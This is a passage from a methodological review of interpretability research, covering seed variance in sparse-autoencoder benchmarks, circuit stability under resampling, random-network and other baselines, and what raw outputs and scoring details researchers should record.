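The four designs may also be about equally good, in which case a metric shouldn't separate them. They do differ in some respects, since their ranking by reconstruction error was the same with every seed. When Chanin compared four much more varied SAEs, the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 instead of 0.08. SAEBench therefore seems able to detect large differences between SAEs, but researchers who propose a new design usually claim a small one.

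### Two metrics that fail for other reasons

More seeds would reduce the noise in SCR and TPP, but Chanin also found evidence that neither is valid. TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs in the more varied group when the test ablated 50 latents or more. If TPP were a valid measure of SAE quality, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse. SCR scores fell for two of the four even at the usual setting of 10 latents.

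Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of directions drawn from a set of 16,384. Because these directions were known, Chanin could check whether SAEs with higher scores had dictionaries closer to them. Sparse probing did well, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.87 when the probe used 16 latents and the SAE was large enough to cover at least part of the concept. TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR's correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 latents, a hand-built perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

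TPP with 500 latents shows that a consistent score can still be misleading. On the Gemma SAE, its standard deviation was only 2.8% of its mean, and the same Matryoshka design came first with all three training seeds, but TPP scores fell as the SAEs trained.

The artificial data may not resemble a real model closely enough. When Chanin changed how often and how strongly the artificial features were active, SCR's correlation with 10 latents ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. That range is still a reason not to rely on SCR, because nobody knows which version of the artificial data is most like a real model.

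### Do two seeds find the same latents?

The training seed affects an SAE's contents as well as its score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A pair counted as shared if it appeared both times and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both directions, where 1 means identical directions.

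Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a good automated interpretability score, but the most similar latent in the other SAE responded to something unrelated.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%.

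| Study | Model | Latents | Matching rule | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 33,000 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,000 | decoder only | about 75% |

The different rules probably account for some of the gap, and dictionary size for more, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three overlap measures, which can differ widely for the same latents. In an invented example, three latents have partners with decoder similarities of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.20, and encoder similarities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.10. The average decoder similarity is 0.63. If a match requires a decoder similarity above 0.7, 67% of the latents have one. If the encoder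 similarity must also be above 0.7, 33% do.

Overlap also depends on training choices. Both studies used SAEs that keep only the *k* most active latents on each token, and both found less overlap as *k* rose. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much steeper fall, from about 64% of latents stable at *k* = 64 to 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. It also offers a check that takes less compute than training many SAEs. Six statistics from a single run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone.

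Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents matter little individually. They switched off some of the stable latents and measured how much reconstruction and next-token prediction worsened. They then switched off four times as many unstable latents, because those are active less often, and performance worsened much less. The unstable latents more often responded to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", and the stable ones to phrases and grammatical roles.

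They also found that the unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same lower-dimensional subspace of the activations. Two SAEs might describe one subspace with different latents, just as two people can correctly describe positions on the same map with different pairs of axes. In a test with artificial data, 80 features with unrestricted directions reappeared in nearly every run, but 20 features confined to a shared plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Sharing a subspace can therefore make latents unstable, though it may not explain all the unstable latents in real models.

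More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older SAE design had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

The two studies are compatible. A score that covers the whole dictionary, such as explained variance, can be steady even though many individual latents change. A claim about one latent is riskier, and other teams can check it directly only if the researchers publish the SAE's weights. A team that retrains from the paper's description may not find the latent. It would help to report how many other seeds produced a matching latent.

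Reusing a seed can also create similarities between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect this helped an earlier study match latents between neighbouring layers.

### How much does a circuit depend on its sample?

To find a circuit automatically, researchers typically estimate each connection's effect for each input, combine the estimates over a dataset, and keep the connections, or edges, with the largest effects. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats the result as a statistical estimate and measures how much it varies. The experiments use GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year than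 the first.

The measurements behind a score already vary from input to input. When Méloux and colleagues measured edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was typically about half its mean. Exact measurement is slow, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients. With one such method, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

They then used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error from one dataset. They drew inputs from the original dataset at random, allowing repeats, to make 100 new datasets, and ran the whole search on each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index:

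overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits. Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have 25 distinct edges in total, so their overlap is 15/25, or 0.6. A dash marks the one combination missing from the results.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
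| Subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Greater-Than | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The overall average was 0.561. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only one of these eight cases passes, and even that one may be an artefact, because the circuits reportedly match the model's output probabilities exactly yet give a different answer on 8% of inputs.

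Stable circuits can still be poor matches for the full model. For subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits had a fairly high overlap of 0.66 but disagreed with the full model on 80% of inputs.

Oddly, rewording the prompts or generating new datasets changed the circuits less than resampling did, and the circuits overlapped by about 0.8 on average. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust. But for Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuits' outputs didn't match the model's on 66% of inputs in the resampling experiment, compared with only about 15% in the other two, so the experiments may have differed in more than the sample.

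The choice of method had an even larger effect. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven configurations were compared with a median circuit, which was identical to the circuit in the first row below.

| How edge effects were combined | Replacement activation | Edges | Overlap with first row | Disagreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum | mean | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| sum | from a corrupted input | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
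| median | from a corrupted input | 10 | 0.086 | 20% |

Papers that report a Jaccard index should also report the number of edges in each circuit, which makes the overlap easier to interpret. The overlap of 0.571 is 16/28, so the second circuit lies entirely within the first. The overlap of 0.086 is 3/35, so the third circuit shares just three edges with the first. Even if all 10 of its edges had been in the first circuit, the overlap would have been only 0.357. The three circuits agree with the model almost equally often, so a reader could not tell from the agreement score alone that they differ.

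Some edges keep appearing when the method changes. Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Of 32,491 possible edges, only 464 appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. A claim about those seven would be much safer than a claim about any one complete circuit. All these figures come from one family of search methods, but any method that averages noisy effects and then applies a cutoff could produce similarly unstable circuits.

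### Why one published seed is not enough

Repeating Chanin's Matryoshka experiment with training seed 0 should give the same best design for sparse probing with one latent, apart from rounding differences. Seeds 1 and 2 each give a different best design. A paper that used only seed 0 and published the seed would have a repeatable result, but that result would depend as much on the seed as on the designs. Publishing the seed still helps other teams find errors in the code, though testing how reliable the score is requires changing the seed.

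Researchers should record which seed varied, how many values they tried, and what stayed fixed. "Five seeds" could mean five evaluations of one SAE or one evaluation each of five SAEs. Evaluating each of three SAEs five times doesn't give 15 independent results for a claim about the design, because there are only three training runs. The number of seeds reported should include any runs left out of the paper, because reporting only the best of ten seeds makes the score misleadingly high.

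Error bars need a definition because a paper could print the standard deviation, the standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval after a "±" sign. For sparse probing with one latent, Chanin's five runs had a mean of 0.722 and a standard deviation of 0.009. The standard error of the mean is 0.009/√5, or 0.004, and the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 0.011. A clear entry would be "0.722, standard deviation 0.009 over five evaluation seeds, one SAE trained once".

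A resampling interval also depends on the unit that researchers resample. Suppose an IOI test has 1,000 sentences built from 10 templates. If researchers resample sentences, nearly every new dataset will contain all 10 templates, so the interval shows how the score might change with new names but not with new templates. Resampling whole templates would test the effect of new templates and would probably give a wider interval. For SAE scores, the equivalent choice is between tokens and documents. Tokens from the same document tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent usually makes the interval too narrow.

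## Which baselines does a score need beside it?

The Gemma SAE that Chanin tested five times had an automated interpretability score of about 0.84, with very little spread, but that score alone doesn't show whether the SAE is any good. If an SAE trained on a network with random weights also scored about 0.84, the score would be no evidence that the Gemma SAE had found anything the model learned. If a much simpler method scored 0.84 on the same Gemma model, there would be little reason to train an SAE.

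A null model is a comparison system in which the claimed effect should be absent. It might be a network with random weights, a dataset with shuffled labels, or a random set of heads the same size as the proposed circuit. A rival method is another way of doing the same job on the same model. For an SAE, the rivals include the model's raw neurons, supervised probes, and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA can score nearly as well as an SAE. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, but PCA with a single component would have explained 99.89%.

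### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | learned | learned |
| Re-randomized, including embeddings | random, same mean and variance as the learned ones | random, same mean and variance as the learned ones |
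| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | learned | random, same mean and variance as the learned ones |
| Step 0 | starting values from before training | starting values from before training |
| Noise control | a new random vector every time a token occurs | learned |

Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation had coordinates and kept the 32 most active latents on each token. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each latent, then judged whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the chance that Llama rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

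In the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random networks' explained variance was also generally closer to the trained network's than to the control's. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results. Loss recovered was not useful for this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly whatever happens to its activations.

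The paper's title is a little too strong for the smallest models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model had relatively low scores, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. In an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer transformers, the scores also separated trained networks from random ones. The data may matter as well. In an earlier study of chess-playing transformers, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

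A random network can produce latents that are easy to describe because each word still enters it as the same vector every time. If the layers preserve enough of that vector, an SAE can give "umbrella" its own latent, and "the word umbrella" is then an accurate description. To check for this, Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens:

entropy = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

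Here *p*ₜ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token *t*, counted over the texts that activate the latent most. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3.

This measure did separate the networks. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it tended to be lower and didn't rise. But it was also high throughout the noise control, whose latents were nearly impossible to describe, so high entropy is a good sign only alongside a high interpretability score. Even then it is a rough guide to abstraction, because a latent for "umbrella", "Umbrella" and "umbrellas" has a higher entropy than one for "umbrella" alone without being much more abstract.

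### Which kind of random?

On several measures, the re-randomized networks were more similar to the trained model than the step 0 network was. Heap and colleagues suspect that training changes the scale of the weights and that their re-randomization preserves the trained scale, which would explain the result. A team that used only the step 0 network as a baseline would have found a larger gap on these measures and might have attributed all of it to learned features.

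A randomized network that keeps the learned embeddings retains what the model learned about individual tokens, so it is a null model for what the layers add. The noise control uses the trained weights, so it isn't a random network, but it is still useful because it shows that the scoring procedure can produce a low score.

Some null models can't test certain claims. A random rotation of the activations preserves all the distances and angles between them, so a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations would normally do just as well as before, and the comparison would be pointless. The same rotation is a sensible null for a claim about individual neurons, because it replaces each neuron with an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

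### Earlier tests on images and words

Researchers tested explanations on random networks well before SAEs. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influence an image classifier. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomized classifiers' weights and found that some methods still produced plausible-looking maps, which suggested those maps depended little on what the classifier had learned. Yona and Greenfeld later argued some of these results were artefacts of the image tasks. Binder and colleagues objected that randomizing only the layers nearest the output leaves strong activations from the earlier layers in place, so even a good map should change only partly.

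A powerful probe can also memorize its training data. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks (2019) test for this by giving every word a random label and using the same label wherever that word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and another scores 95% and 70%, the second is much better evidence about the model's activations despite its lower accuracy on parts of speech.

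Ordinary label shuffling would not detect this, because it gives "bank" a new random label each time the word appears. The probe then has no consistent label to memorize, and its accuracy on new text falls to chance however powerful it is.

### Testing against explicit alternatives

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that interpretability has similar false positives, and that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternative explanations. Correcting for multiple tests removes the easy false positives, but not effects that are large compared with guessing and no larger than in a random network.

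For these, they propose running the whole analysis on *B* null models as well as on the real one:

*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

If 7 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, *p* is 8/101, or 0.079. The lowest possible *p* is 0.048 (1/21) with 20 random networks and 0.5 with one. A paper that compares its SAE with only one random network therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold by this test, however large the gap.

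They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each.

| Property | Model | Null model | Compared with a trivial guess | Compared with the null models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all weights random | every layer far above | no layer distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | all weights random | above | only the middle layers above |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | layers random, embeddings kept | far above, even before the first layer | final layers clearly above |

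The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because the test may have been weak. Each probe trained on about 900 sentences with 768 numbers per sentence, so it could easily overfit. The gap between trained and random networks also grew in later layers.

The geography result is more informative. Before any layer had run, the embeddings of place names gave an *R*² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average location. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, but mostly because the random networks' scores varied so little. The actual improvement was slight. A researcher who compared the last layer only with guessing would have credited the layers with a lot of information that was already in the embeddings.

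Beating random networks rules out only one alternative, and Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call it a low bar. In their smallest example, two units A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A matches the model perfectly when everything else is set to 0, as do a circuit containing only B and one containing both. Neither random networks nor a preference for small circuits could help choose between them. But if researchers set A to 1 while the input is 0, the model outputs 1 and the B-only circuit outputs 0. Only the circuit containing both units still matches the model when researchers intervene this way on both A and B.

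Backup heads cause this problem in the IOI circuit. When several circuits have passed every test so far, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of picking one. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

### A high score on a random network may be correct

Heap and colleagues raise an objection to their own test. A random network may preserve or even strengthen sparse patterns in its input, and an SAE that finds those patterns would be describing the network correctly.

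In toy experiments, they passed artificial data through small random networks and trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs could describe the outputs almost as sparsely when the input was pure noise as when it was built from sparse features. Some of the sparsity may therefore come from the architecture, though the experiments don't show how much of the effect in language models comes from the architecture and how much from the text. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues similarly point out that much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

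Whether a null model undermines a result depends on the claim. A report claiming that "training taught the model this concept" should state how far the trained model's score exceeds the null model's. This comparison is unnecessary for a claim such as "this latent is active on the word umbrella", which can be true of a random network.

### Are raw neurons already good enough?

A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how much the choice of rival method and data can matter. Researchers adopted SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. He estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. In a 2023 project, OpenAI had counted only about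 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models, tools and criteria, and Cammarata says the 90% depends on how many weak activations researchers include and what they count as one job.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then took measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted whether a neuron would fire on a passage with 95% accuracy, but the test was easy because the comparison passages were random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the vague description "American places" would do nearly as well as "Colorado", because little random text mentions either.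 Comparison passages about Utah and Nevada would separate the two descriptions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each one needed to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Whether larger models look cleaner therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

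The result for Goodfire's model also depended on what was counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the figure under the same rule is about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12% are enough.

Part of the apparent cleanness may come from the router. An expert's neurons receive only the tokens sent to that expert, so they can look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may be different, because its routing depends less on which token it is handling. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Lee and Wermter, 2026) found that expert neurons respond to fewer unrelated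 concepts than neurons in ordinary MLPs, while Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar. Until someone resolves this disagreement, a result on one kind of model shouldn't be assumed to hold for the other.

How well neurons appear to perform also depends on the baseline. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search and similarity search, but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. The comparison with search matters most to a team with no labels, and the comparison with classifiers matters most to a team with thousands of them, so a paper that reported only one would mislead some readers.

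The definition of a job matters too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a Llama neuron that promotes the token "John" in questions about both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to have two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output.

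The choice of text may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the neuron results would hold up on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post has no experiments, so the results may hold up well. It also suggests that any method should beat the simple baseline of predicting the model's behaviour just by reading the prompt.

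### What to record about each baseline

Researchers should first record how they built the baseline. For a random network, that means which weights they replaced, what distribution they drew the new ones from, and whether they kept the original embeddings. For random circuits, it means the size, the unit used to measure it, and whether the heads or edges came from the same layers as the proposed circuit. A circuit in the last few layers might beat random heads from the whole model merely because late heads affect the output more directly.

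Tuning effort is easy to leave out of a report, but it can decide which method scores higher. If researchers try 30 settings for their SAE and one for the probe, the extra tuning alone gives the SAE an advantage. They should report how many settings they tried for each method, and what training data and labels each method used.

The record should also include how many null models the researchers drew and how many times they trained each method. Extra runs take little compute for probes, which can reuse saved activations. They take far more for SAEs, since 20 random networks mean training 20 more SAEs for every layer tested. A paper with only two or three null models can still report them, but it shouldn't claim statistical significance.

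Finally, every baseline needs a score on the same examples, with the same tokens excluded. Suppose an SAE-based classifier gets 850 of 1,000 texts right and a rival gets 840. If they disagree on only 10 texts and the SAE is right on all of them, the SAE is very probably better, because equally good methods would split that way about once in a thousand tries. If they disagree on 200 texts and the SAE is right on 105, the difference could easily be luck. The totals are the same in both cases, so readers need the result for each text.

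## Which raw outputs should be kept, and what if the model or the scorer is closed?

Raw outputs are the per-example values behind a reported score, such as the model's loss on each token, the logit difference on each IOI sentence, or a judge's verdict on each text. With these values, another team can check the arithmetic, try a different formula, or compare two methods example by example without running the model.

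### What an average leaves out

In SAEBench's automated interpretability test, Karvonen and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. For each latent, they give the judge a description and 14 passages, and it lists the passages it predicts will activate the latent. Two of the 14 are the passages where the latent was most active, two are sampled in a way that favours high activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of the 14 passages that the judge classifies correctly.

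The table shows three possible results for one latent, assuming none of the random passages activates it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and the share of inactive passages that it rejects.

| Judge's answers | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| accepts 2 of the 4 activating passages and no others | 86% | 75% |
| accepts all 4 activating passages and 2 random ones | 86% | 90% |
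| accepts nothing | 71% | 50% |

The first two results have the same accuracy, but the first description is probably too narrow and the second too broad. A judge that rejects everything still scores 0.71, so the 0.84 that Chanin measured for a Gemma SAE is less impressive than it looks. Readers could calculate balanced accuracy from the individual verdicts, but not from the average alone.

Similarly, if researchers studying a circuit save its logit differences and the full model's for every sentence, readers can average them in either order, find the sentences with extreme scores, and resample whole templates to get an interval.

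Saved outputs can be reused for new tests. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL and then predict each neuron's activation on every token of some test texts. They released the descriptions, the texts, the true activations and GPT-4's predictions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used the released descriptions to run a different test and found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

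Three years after the release, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the scores of 400 neurons from the saved predictions and matched every published value almost exactly, without running GPT-4. Chen then gave the same neurons to Jev, a newer commercial model. Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4 0.160 on the original formula, the correlation between predicted and true activations, and Jev scored higher on 256 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 was slightly ahead on rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, at 0.083 to 0.074, but the difference could be due to chance. Whether Jev is the better predictor therefore depends on the formula, and nobody could have discovered this from the published averages.

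### How much to store

Suppose researchers run SAEBench on an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where each activation has 2,304 coordinates. They test each of 1,000 latents on 14 passages of 21 tokens, the settings described in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). The estimates below allow one byte for each verdict or correct answer, two for each coordinate, and four for each token ID, latent activation or loss.

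| Output | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| verdicts and right answers for 14,000 passages | 28 kB |
| token IDs and latent activations for those passages | 2.4 MB |
| three losses per token (normal, with the SAE, ablated) for 410,000 tokens | 4.9 MB |
| residual stream vectors for the 4.1 million tokens used to measure L0 | 19 GB |

The first three rows total less than 8 MB, so there is little reason not to publish them. The judge's prompts and replies would add perhaps another 10 MB.

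If the model is open, researchers can leave out most of the vectors, because anyone can regenerate them from the token IDs. A random sample is still worth keeping to check the regenerated vectors against. When Chen recomputed some stored latent activations for GPT-2 small, the new values had a median correlation of 0.082 with the old ones. Chen had left out the BOS token, and adding it raised the correlation to 0.978.

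For some files, a hash is enough. This is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it almost certainly changes if even one character of the file does. Hashes suit data that must match exactly, such as model weights, token IDs and prompts. Activations are a poor fit because rounding on another GPU would change the hash even if the values agreed to three digits. If copyright prevents researchers from republishing a text, they can give its hash and its position in a public dataset.

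### Why the processing steps belong with the data

A table of verdicts lets readers recompute the average but doesn't show how the researchers produced the table. Psychology has good evidence on how much this matters. The Institute for Replication asked independent teams to reproduce the results of articles published in *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) summarises 67 team reports on 64 articles.

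| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| authors' final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Missing files explain part of the drop. Authors had shared the complete final dataset in 74.6% of cases, but complete raw data and data-cleaning scripts in only 46.3% each. These percentages match 50 and 31 of the 67 reports. If a full reproduction always required complete data, the teams succeeded in 39 of 50 cases with the final dataset (78%) and 19 of 31 with the raw data (61%). Reproduction therefore seems to have been harder when teams had to rebuild the final dataset, even with complete raw data.

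Written instructions helped only if they were clear. Teams fully reproduced the results from the final dataset for 14 of the 16 packages with a clear README, 14 of the 29 with an unclear one, and 11 of the 22 with none. Brodeur and colleagues caution that these groups are small and that a clear README may simply be a sign of a careful researcher. Some teams also found packages that seemed to have changed since publication, so the post recommends archives that keep permanent versions.

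In interpretability, the raw data are the texts and the model. The processing steps include cutting texts into passages, masking special tokens, setting the threshold at which a latent counts as active, and dropping latents that are rarely active. Researchers should release the script for these steps along with the verdicts, even if the steps seem routine.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To score interpretability automatically, researchers first run the model on a large body of text and save where each latent is active. A language model called the explainer then writes a description of each latent, and the judge tests the descriptions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares several tests, including the three most common.

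| Test | What the judge sees besides the description | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | a text | how active the latent is on each token |
| Detection | several unmarked passages | which passages activate the latent |
| Fuzzing | several passages with some tokens marked | whether the marked tokens fit the description |

Suppose the description is "words for American football positions". In detection, the judge should accept a passage about a tight end and reject one about the names of months. In fuzzing, it should accept the first passage if the marks are on "tight end" but reject it if they are on "about".

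A paper should name the test as well as the score, because a latent can do well on one test and badly on another. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that responds to web addresses containing a query. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because the judge could easily recognise a marked link, but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge had to work out which parts of the link activated the latent. Another latent, for verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection.

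The simulation score is usually a single correlation over all the tokens in all the test texts. Chen splits it into two parts:

*r* = *r*ᵥᵥ √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*ᵦ *η* *η̂*

Here *r*ᵥᵥ is the correlation within texts, after subtracting each text's average, and *r*ᵦ is the correlation between the averages. *η*² is the share of the variance in true activations due to differences between texts, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions. A judge that can identify which texts activate a neuron, but not which tokens, predicts the same value for every token in a text. The within-text term is then zero, so the score can be at most *η*.

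In the data from Bills and colleagues, *η* averages 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Someone who knew each text's average activation exactly, but nothing about individual tokens, would therefore outscore GPT-4. The split also shows that 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4 comes from differences between texts. Chen could calculate this only because the release included a prediction for every token.

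Fuzzing has a different weakness, which Chen found in runs saved by Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs and descriptions of their latents. Across 1,001 runs on 500 GPT-2 small latents, the judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. The middle token was nearly always marked in activating passages, because most of them had their strongest activation there, but it was rarely marked in inactive passages. A rule that ignored the description and accepted any passage with a marked middle token scored 0.979.

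But Neuronpedia had saved the passages and verdicts without the marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks from the current code and guess which version had produced them. Saving the marks would have taken only a few more bytes per passage and made the guess unnecessary. If the marks in the inactive passages had instead been at random positions, the rule would have scored 0.880 and beaten the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The general finding does not depend on this guess, because a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

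The judges may not have used the shortcut in the data. They mostly answered correctly when the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such passages per judge. Chen also tested whether the centred passages changed which latents Jev scored highest, and found no clear evidence that they did.

### What to record about the scoring

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much each choice in this process matters for individual latents. They used the intraclass correlation:

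ICC = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

An ICC of 1 means each latent keeps its score when the choice changes, and 0 means a latent's score in one condition does not help predict its score in another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
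| source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Chanin's finding that the automated interpretability score barely moves between runs does not necessarily contradict these figures, because Chanin measured an average over 1,000 latents. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that mean detection scores were steady, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, while the scores of individual latents changed a great deal. An average may therefore be reliable enough to describe an SAE even if a list of its ten most interpretable latents is not.

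Some of the instability may be real, since a latent for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia than on computer code. That can't explain all of it, because scores also changed between two collections of general web text. The ICC can also be low because the latents all have similar scores.

The following table lists what a record of an automated interpretability score should include.

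| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| explainer and judge, with exact version and number format | both affect the score, and a name such as "Llama 70B" covers several versions |
| full prompts, including worked examples | the judge may respond to the wording |
| number of passages per prompt | the judge sees them together, so its verdicts may not be independent |
| temperature, seed and length limit | they affect the judge's replies |
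| source, length and position of the passages | a centred passage can reveal the answer |
| how the inactive passages and any marks were chosen | random passages make an easy test |
| how latents were chosen, and how many were dropped | rare latents may be harder to describe |

*Group-SAE* (2024) is a good example of several of these. It names gemini-2.0-flash-001 as both explainer and judge, and reports using 64 random latents per SAE, 10 million tokens of text, and 20 32-token passages per description. Half of the passages activate the latent and half are random.

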